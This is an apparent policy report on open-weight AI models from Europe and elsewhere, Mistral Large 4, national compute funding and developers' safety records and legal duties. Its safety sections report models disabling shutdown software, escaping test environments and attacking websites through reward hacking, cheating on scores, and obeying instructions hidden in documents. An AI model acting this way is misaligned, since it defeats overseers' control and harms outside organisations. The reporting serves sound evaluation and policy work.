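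The Chinese government's support could also weaken if its interests changed. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security, and releasing an open-weight model makes most of its intellectual property public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China added algorithms to its list of controlled exports, also in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. If the United States put sanctions on Moonshot, the Chinese government could respond by delaying licences for new models.

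Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects the draft controls to make Indian companies less certain about future releases and commercial use. An Indian company can save the weights it uses now, check that several hosts can run them, and test a replacement from another country before it needs one. These steps would protect it from a sudden cut-off like the one in June, but not from a gradual end to new releases, unless a developer outside the United States and China can make a good enough replacement.

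## Developers in Europe and in other countries outside the United States and China

The French company Mistral comes closest to making such a replacement. In October 2026, it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Developers in at least seven other countries outside the United States and China have also published models, many with government support. But some of these models began as Chinese ones, and almost all the developers need American chips.

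Besides the developer's nationality, an Indian company looking for a backup needs to know who trained the base model, who supplied the chips and money for the training, how good the resulting model is, and whether the company can keep a copy.

| Model | Own base model? | Chips and data centres | Owner and funders | Nearness to the frontier | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, France (October 2026) | Yes | Nvidia chips in Mistral's own data centres | Private; investors include Samsung, ASML, Nvidia and an EU-backed fund | Behind several Chinese open-weight models | Open, but hosts need a licence |
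| Apertus, Switzerland (September 2025) | Yes | Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer | Public universities and the national supercomputing centre | Far behind | Open, with data and code |
| K2 Think V2, United Arab Emirates (January 2026) | Yes, though version 1 used Qwen | American chips, which need US export approval | A state-founded university | Behind Mistral | Open, with data and code |
| K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, South Korea (early 2026) | Yes, as the state requires | Mainly Nvidia chips, with state help | Private companies in a state contest | Behind Mistral | Open |
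| Command A, Canada (March 2025) | Yes | Rented, partly with federal money | Cohere, a private company | Far behind | Open for non-commercial use |
| Sarvam-105B, India (early 2026) | Yes | Nvidia chips from a subsidised national pool | Sarvam AI, a private company | Behind Mistral | Open |
| Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan (March 2026) | No, DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek's for pretraining | Private, with state support | Near its base model, from December 2024 | Open |
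| Sea-Lion v4, Singapore (November 2025) | No, Qwen | Alibaba's for pretraining | A government programme | Near its base model, from April 2025 | Open |

Artificial Analysis ranks Mistral's Large 4 as the most intelligent model made outside the United States and China, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026). The other developers in the table are therefore behind Mistral, which is itself behind several Chinese companies.

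### Mistral Large 4

Mistral first offered Large 4 on 6 October, as a preview on its own service. It promised only that the weights would be out by the end of the month, but *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral released them on 29 October, after three more weeks of training.

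*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, below models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. That score can't be compared with the current leaders' scores because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed many of the tests on 27 October. On the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The best downloadable models at the time, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32.

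Artificial Analysis gave no score for Large 4 when it announced the new version of its index. But Mistral's documentation for the released model ranks Large 4 below Chinese open models on the index, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If the documentation refers to the new version of the index, Large 4 scored at most 32, at least 26 points behind Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 later took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

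Mistral's own claims concern narrower skills, especially programming. It reports that Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, an unpublished test of whether the people who maintain a program would accept a model's changes. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had used its own test software and measured a version of the DeepSeek model at 28% and Opus 5.5 at 46%. Large 4 led the downloadable models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, with 41%. Six days later, Moonshot took the lead by releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 67%.

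Mistral also reports that human graders, comparing code without knowing which model had written it, preferred Large 4's to Kimi K3's in 64% of cases, but to Opus 5.5's in only 22%.

Large 4 does better at defending software, scoring 51% on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws. Mistral writes that the model leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security, but its chart for this test shows DeepSeek's model at 57% and Xiaomi's at 56%. On one part of the test, the preview scored 82%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Hugging Face ran into similar refusals in July, so a security team could sensibly choose a weaker model that doesn't refuse such tasks.

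The model is also fairly practical to run. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1 TB and just fit on one server with eight H200 chips, half as many as Kimi K3 needs. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens on its own service, about a nineteenth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

Its licence lets a company modify the model and use it commercially, but according to news.at, anyone who offers the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Moonshot requires this only of hosts with more than $20 million in revenue. The European Open Source AI Index lists Mistral's previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a more permissive licence that lets anyone resell a model. The change would hardly affect a hospital that runs the model on its own server, but one that rents access could choose only among the hosts Mistral has approved.

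Mistral reserves a cybersecurity version of its model for partners it has vetted, starting with the French company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral therefore controls who can use it, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The fact that Mistral is French would not help a bank in Mumbai that failed the vetting.

### Mistral's owners, computers and customers

In September, Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly twice its value a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). The Business Times' *Mistral raises record 3 billion euros in Samsung-led round* also lists as investors Nvidia, the state of Luxembourg, funds managed by BlackRock, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. ASML had paid €1.3 billion for an 11% stake in 2025. If the €21 billion includes the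 new money, the latest round's investors together bought about 14% of Mistral, so Samsung's purchase can't have given it control.

The European Commission has an indirect interest in Mistral because it backs the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's funding round. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* names the Spanish bank Santander as another backer of the fund.

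Mistral works with more than 125 large organisations, and its customers include Airbus, BMW and ASML. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, expects annualised revenue to pass $1 billion this year. He argues that relying on Chinese models is risky because nobody knows when upgrades will come or whether China will restrict exports. He has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the Chinese draft rules appeared only weeks after he made it.

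Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the cluster was equivalent to about 9,500 H100s. OpenAI was using about 180 times as much compute as this cluster provided at the end of 2025.

Mistral has not said how long the training took. If the 3,800 chips ran for 90 days at a third of their maximum speed, they would have performed about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the largest released Chinese model is thought to have used. Renting the equivalent in H100s at Hyperstack's rate of $2 an hour would cost about $41 million. The total cost would be much higher, because a developer also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and later training. Many governments could afford a single run of this size, but they would find it harder to pay for a better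 one every year.

Mistral is trying to get more compute. It has borrowed $830 million for a data centre outside Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets a goal of up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030 and asks European companies to commit to buying some of it years ahead. The Paypers reports a slower pace, with the capacity Mistral owns roughly doubling in five years.

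Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, reports that Microsoft will provide some of the money, spending billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure, and will let its cloud customers use Mistral's French data centres. The companies' statement, carried by AAP, adds that Mistral's models will also run on systems with no outside connection. A US order to Microsoft could cut off customers who reach Mistral through Microsoft's cloud. It would not shut down the French data centres, but Mistral might have to repay its loans without Microsoft, its largest tenant.

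Mistral depends on Nvidia in several ways. Nvidia makes the chips Mistral uses, owns some of its shares, offers Large 4 through its own services and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, where Mistral posted the model's weights. A French ministry that switches from Claude to Large 4 no longer needs Anthropic's permission, but it still depends on Nvidia and the US government for more chips.

### Other models trained from scratch

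Swiss public institutions, rather than a company, developed Apertus. The federal technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, on the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. Their 2025 technical report describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training code, copies of the models saved during training and the means to reconstruct the training data, and they allow anyone to resell the models.

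Apertus is small and more than a year old, and it would be a poor choice for a day-long programming job. But if all three institutions abandoned it, another university could continue training it from any of the saved copies. Nobody can do this with Large 3, because Mistral gave no information about its training data.

The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on state-backed models. Its Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The licence barred others from selling access to the model without permission. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The next version, released in January 2026, used a 70-billion-parameter base model that the university had trained itself. The country therefore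 no longer needs Alibaba for this line of models, but it still needs US government approval to import the most advanced American chips.

South Korea's government made independence a condition of its support. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and asked them to build models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's best. It planned to drop the weakest teams at regular reviews. At the first review, in January 2026, it eliminated NC AI for a low score and Naver for using a component from Qwen that turns images into numbers. Naver had trained the rest of its model itself.

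A Korean hospital might not care where one component came from if the model reads its X-rays well and the licence lets the hospital keep a copy. The rule makes more sense as training for the developers. A team that has built every part of a model can build the next one even if Alibaba stops publishing its models. But it has to use time and chips to build parts it could have had for free.

Canada has put much of its hope in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments. In December 2024, the federal government promised Cohere up to 240 million Canadian dollars for compute in a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. Cohere published the weights of Command A for non-commercial use only, so businesses needed its agreement to use the model commercially. Le Café du Geek reports that Cohere began a record fundraising round on the same day that Mistral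 released Large 4.

India approved about $1.2 billion in 2024 for its IndiaAI Mission, which rents out chips at subsidised prices. It gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100 chips. Sarvam had built an earlier model, Sarvam-M, on a Mistral model, but in early 2026 it released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, both trained from scratch. These meet Mint's conditions for an Indian tool, though Shah and Raman's objection to the cost still applies.

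### National models built on foreign ones

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, made Rakuten AI 3.0 by adapting DeepSeek V3 for Japanese, which is cheaper than training a model from scratch. A government programme supported the work. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of Sea-Lion for South-East Asian languages on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

To adapt a model in this way, a developer usually does the following:

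1. It downloads the base model and checks that the licence allows changes.
2. It continues the training on a large amount of local text.
3. It trains the model on questions and answers in the local languages, so that it follows instructions well.
4. It tests the result with local speakers and publishes the weights.

AI Singapore used roughly 100 billion tokens for the second step. By the usual estimate, this took about 2 × 10^22 operations, compared with 6.3 × 10^24 for the larger Apertus model. Singapore's regional model therefore took about 1/330 of the computation, not counting the pretraining that Alibaba had already done.

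A hospital in Jakarta can run Sea-Lion on its own machines, keep patients' records there and get better Indonesian than Alibaba's original model offered. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take back the hospital's copy.

Singapore still depends on Alibaba for the next base model. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, AI Singapore could continue to improve how well Sea-Lion handles its languages, but the model's underlying ability to reason or write code would stay close to that of a Qwen model from 2025. A government that worries about the political slant of Chinese models would also have to test Sea-Lion for it, since the Singaporean name doesn't guarantee that the slant is absent.

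Neither project is tied to its current supplier. Sea-Lion began in 2023 with small models trained from scratch, and later versions used base models from Meta and Google before AI Singapore turned to Qwen. Rakuten built its first model on one of Mistral's. Both changed supplier when a better model became available, and they could do so again. They mainly depend on someone publishing good base models, so Large 4 makes their supply more secure even if they never use it.

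### Public money beside the leaders' spending

The European Union's largest public response is a plan for AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which European developers could use. In February 2025, the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them. A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres within four years, more than twenty times as much. Both amounts are planned rather than already spent, and the European fund is meant to attract private investment.

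If the EU built all five and filled them with chips like Mistral's, they would hold the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s. This is about three-quarters of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and companies and researchers across the continent would have to share it.

The British government has set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British companies. That is roughly a fifth of what Mistral raised in one round. In November 2025, the government also promised to buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British start-ups if the chips perform well enough. This could help a small chip designer find its first customer, but British hospitals would still depend on Nvidia.

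These comparisons show that public money on this scale will not buy a lead over OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments that only want a dependable backup can spend much less. One gigafactory would have about 26 times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4, enough for several European developers to train models of that size each year. Europe's harder problem may then be finding enough good researchers and enough customers who prefer European models to Claude.

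### Concentration at home

A government can also use its money to create a new dominant supplier. Suppose a country's public bodies buy equal amounts of AI from four foreign companies. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the market scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. The government then moves 70% of its spending to a national champion and leaves 10% with each of three foreign suppliers. The score rises to 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200, but the share that a foreign government could cut off falls from 100% to 30%.

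Whether that is a good exchange depends on how easily the country could replace its champion. Under Large 4's licence, a ministry unhappy with Mistral's service would have to run the model itself or choose a host that Mistral has approved. The European Commission has therefore helped to fund a company that can decide who else may sell its best model. Mistral can reply that it needs the income to pay for training.

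State ownership brings a different risk. In the Emirates, the government funds the institutes that train the models. The country's national security adviser chairs G42, the technology group that helped to release K2 Think and is building a vast data centre campus with American partners. An Emirati company is better protected than it was in 2023 if foreign suppliers cut off its access to AI, but it has few domestic alternatives if officials object to how it uses the technology. Published weights help somewhat, as long as the company has its own machines to run the models.

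South Korea's contest initially avoids relying on a single company, but the ministry planned from the start to reduce the field to two. LG and SK were already among the country's largest business groups. If they win, Korean customers will depend less on foreign suppliers and more on companies that already sell them phone contracts and household appliances.

Elsewhere, the dominant company could be a cloud provider. Canada's support for Cohere pays for compute from CoreWeave, and other developers may rent from Amazon or Microsoft. A country could have several competing national models that would all stop running if one foreign host withdrew. Mistral's own data centres protect it from this, but others could come to depend on it for cloud computing. It already sells capacity outside Europe, and in August it announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company (Mistral, 2026).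 If Saudi Arabia came to rely on Mistral's updates, it would have replaced one foreign supplier with another, though perhaps one it considers less likely to cut it off.

### The case for shared and public projects

The best argument for a shared project is that it can be set up so that nobody can withdraw the resulting model. Apertus comes close to this because no shareholder needs a return from it, any hosting company may sell access to it, and others could continue the work if the Swiss government stopped funding it.

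The Swiss could also train a much larger model. Their supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, so its total computing speed is similar to that of the 3,800 newer chips used to train Large 4. Training a model of that size would occupy the whole machine for months, and climate scientists and physicists also use it. Several countries could spread that burden by taking turns with their machines or sharing one of the planned gigafactories. If ten countries evenly split a hypothetical budget of $500 million a year for compute, staff and data, each would pay $50 million. LeCun's Project Tapestry would divide the work in a similar way.

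Rules about access would matter as much as the money. A gigafactory could reserve part of its computing time for universities and small developers, so that the company with the largest budget can't book all of it. Governments could also require the developers they support to release weights that any hosting company may offer, and pay a larger share of the training cost in return. The partners should keep complete copies of the data and code in more than one country, so that the government where the data centre is located can't end the project by closing it.

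The strongest reason to doubt a shared project is that it would be slow, since ten governments would have to agree on languages, data and contracts while Moonshot and Anthropic release new models every few months. Most office workers would keep using the best model available, and a backup that nobody uses tends to lose its funding. Public projects also haven't yet produced a model as strong as Large 4. But a shared project could be useful without winning many customers. If it maintained a model good enough for hospital records and tax letters, with hosts in several countries ready to run it, a foreign government would do less damage by cutting off access, and Mistral would find it harder to raise its prices.

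## How safety practice and legal duties differ by developer and country

A hospital that downloads a model depends on how its developer trained and tested it. People who call Chinese open-weight models unsafe may mean that nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, which is also true of Meta's Muse Spark Open. They may instead mean that Chinese developers test their models less thoroughly, which would be a problem even if the models were closed.

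### Openness and conduct

Anthropic can monitor how customers use Fable 5.2, close a criminal's account, and fix a safeguard after someone bypasses it. Moonshot can do the same for customers of its own service, but not for people who run their own copies of Kimi. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights.

When people run an open-weight model themselves, the only safeguards left are those inside the model, and users can often train those away. When CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests, it therefore called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

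A developer's conduct includes how carefully it tests a model, what it tells outsiders about the results, and how well it protects unreleased weights from theft. Readers can separate the risks of a release practice from the risks of a developer's conduct by imagining a change in only the release practice or only the developer.

| Problem | If the same developer kept the model closed | If a more careful developer published the weights |
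|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall copies | Solved | Remains |
| Users can train away refusals | Mostly solved | Remains, though the model may know less that is dangerous |
| The developer did little testing | Remains | Solved |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in an email | Remains | Reduced |

Openness also makes a developer's conduct before release matter more. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous ability in Fable a month after release, it could add a safeguard for every user that day. If Moonshot discovered one in Kimi, it could publish a safer version, but criminals would keep using the old one.

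### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent comparison of developers' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how its model performs on safety benchmarks, and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores.

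| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
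| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 points and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, so a hospital that insists on an American developer could get the company ranked first or the one ranked seventh. xAI keeps its flagship model closed but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which publish weights. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the world's strictest AI laws.

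The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment, where reviewers need documents describing a company's tests. They did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which covers benchmark results and known incidents. A company that tested carefully but published nothing would get much the same grade as one that did no testing. To reduce this problem, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and sent all the companies a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it and took the last four places.

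Some indicators are also open to criticism. Companies score points on one for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence. A third measures whether a company stops customers from training away its safeguards, which a developer of open-weight models can hardly do. These are only three of the 37 indicators, so they probably don't explain the large differences. For users of open-weight models, a bigger problem is that the index leaves out Moonshot, which makes the strongest one. Companies also rarely disclose how well they protect their weights from theft, so the index can't compare them on this.

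The leading companies also scored low. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control far more capable systems, and none had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Any further retreat could affect Anthropic's customers, because the company can change its safeguards at any time. A hospital with a saved copy of Kimi K3 is affected only by what Moonshot did before July, at least until it wants a newer model.

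### The US government's tests

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tests the models themselves, so a company can't fail simply by publishing too little. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could derail AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on the leading American models. Some of them sent simulated phishing emails or gave away passwords in the simulation. In another test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, and the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

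One objection is that the evaluator has a national interest in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the word "adversary". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" in them.

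CAISI's later results suggest that it does report findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable American ones, but by May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI reported that no publicly known attack had hijacked GLM-5.2, and that the model withstood new attacks better than the other open-weight models tested. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build attacks step by step. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though many more than American ones. Safety practice therefore also varies within China, and Z.ai seems to take more care than DeepSeek.

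Two features of CAISI's comparisons may make American developers look better as a group than they are. The American models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead the Safety Index, and including xAI's models might have made the American average much worse. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with the extra filters their developers provide. This comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between a downloaded model and a closed service, but less fair to Z.ai as a developer, because its own service might have filters that CAISI's copy lacked.

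Political slant is a different kind of safety problem. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, about topics on which the Chinese Communist Party has official positions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore would have good reason to worry about this slant, though a Canadian hospital might never notice it. CAISI measured agreement with only one government's talking points, so the results can't show whether American models favour the US government's.

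Evaluators outside the US government have also found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose main members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model was safer than earlier V4 versions. But when warned that software was about to shut it down, the model disabled that software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun took no money or computing resources from DeepSeek. The group cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

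The American start-up Gray Swan published a comparison in December that covers more developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. The most vulnerable was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia in California. Instructions hidden in material it was reading compromised it within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model. On a separate test of whether models cheat to get a high score, three closed American models differed widely. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google made both the model that best resisted manipulation and one of the models that cheated most, so even a developer's name is an uncertain guide to how a particular model will behave.

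### Models that left their test environments

Closed models caused the most serious testing failures that developers disclosed in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had got past security controls during testing and attacked outside websites, according to Ding and Anderson. The July break-in at Hugging Face was one of these incidents. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not try to break into other organisations' websites.

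Publishing weights did not cause these incidents. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack mainly to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In a 2016 example, a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. Alibaba's Qwen team argued in June that reward hacking is inevitable when developers keep training a model towards an imperfect goal. If the team is right, developers in every country have to contain reward hacking because they cannot eliminate it.

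Developers differ more in what they disclose. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for similar incidents. He found agents that had crashed internal systems or exploited network access that their test environments already allowed, but none that had broken out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside company's systems. Chinese models may have caused fewer serious incidents, or Chinese laboratories may not report them. Many of these laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policy.

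To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents even though no comprehensive federal law required it. But the Safety Index found that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after the company had been using them widely in-house for some time. A dangerous model could therefore cause harm before any outsider had examined it, whether or not its developer planned to release the weights.

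### Evidence of misuse

On 17 October 2026, a Chinese-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA began attacking organisations with the help of a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike counted targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and nuclear power. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in all, and CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of them.

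A person directed the attacks, and a freely available program called ARTEX divided the work among several AI agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the agents planning one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's April prices for V4 Pro, reading them would have cost about $2,400, or as little as $20 if most of the text was repeated and qualified for a discount. ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October because people were misusing it, but copies are still circulating. Copies of a dangerous open-weight model would also keep circulating if its developer withdrew it.

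The attacks are weaker evidence against open weights than they first appear. ARTEX can also work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the group used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. If the attackers used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, DeepSeek would be at fault for poor monitoring, because it could have noticed them and closed their accounts. It could not have done so if they ran their own copy.

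TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the groups like DeepSeek's models because they are cheap and adaptable and have few safeguards. TeamT5 had found no attacks using Kimi K3, which it thinks costs too much to run. Attackers also misused ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code, but Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says Western models' safeguards take much more effort to bypass. Safeguards on closed models therefore seem to discourage attackers but not stop them.

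Chinese developers have begun to remove some dangerous abilities from their models before release. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model in November, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the Chinese government's proposed export ban on AI that can attack critical infrastructure. But Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the government published the draft ban, so it must have chosen the training data before then, perhaps because officials had already signalled their concerns.

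Xiaojian Li, who founded Fangcun AI, considers leaving out hacking material a good but imperfect compromise. Moonshot removed dangerous material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's most restricted model on an important hacking benchmark. General programming skill is also useful for hacking, and a developer can't remove it without ruining the model for honest programmers.

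### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Supporters of open weights answer that defenders can use the same models. Whether that is enough depends partly on arithmetic, because an attacker may need to find only one flaw while a defender has to repair all of them:

chance that at least one flaw stays open = 1 − (chance of repairing each flaw in time)^(number of flaws)

Suppose a company has 100 serious security flaws and a 99% chance of repairing each one before attackers find it. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that attackers find at least one flaw before it is repaired. If AI raises the chance of a timely repair to 99.9%, that risk falls to under 10%. But if attackers get the same AI and the company keeps repairing flaws at its old speed, the chance of repairing each flaw in time might fall to 97%, which would raise the risk to 95%. An open-weight model could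 therefore make a well-run software company safer and an understaffed hospital less safe, even though both can download it.

The formula leaves out defences that still work after an attacker finds a flaw, such as staff who notice the intrusion or systems that limit what one stolen password can open. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. Many clinics and town councils fit that description better than a bank does.

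Open-weight models can help defenders. When Claude refused to help Hugging Face, Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A bank can also host an open-weight model privately to examine sensitive records without sending them to another company, and AISI's researchers need weights for some safety research. A developer could offer trusted defenders a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but small organisations may struggle to get approved.

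The argument for publishing weights is strongest for abilities that attackers could easily get elsewhere. If a criminal can already do the same thing with last year's open-weight model, withholding this year's weights mostly inconveniences defenders. The argument is much weaker for a new ability that nobody can yet defend against, and weakest in biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years.

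### What the law requires

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Each developer has to:

1. keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see;
2. give useful information to companies that build on the model;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of what it trained the model on.

A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and keep the model secure.

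The exemption is narrow for other reasons too. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it restricts commercial use or requires some users to get a separate one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 would probably fail for this reason alone. Kimi K3 would exceed 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, which is not much for a large modern model. The Swiss Apertus models can keep the exemption because they were trained with less computation and anyone may resell them.

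The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, and companies that don't sign it still have to obey the Act. The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Developers of the largest models who sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and share it with the AI Office, but they don't always have to publish it. Mistral could therefore follow the Code while outsiders see little evidence of it, which might partly explain its low score on the Safety Index.

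The United States has no federal equivalent. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical incidents to the state. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties if they train a model that large. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Safety Index also lists an Illinois law, SB 315.

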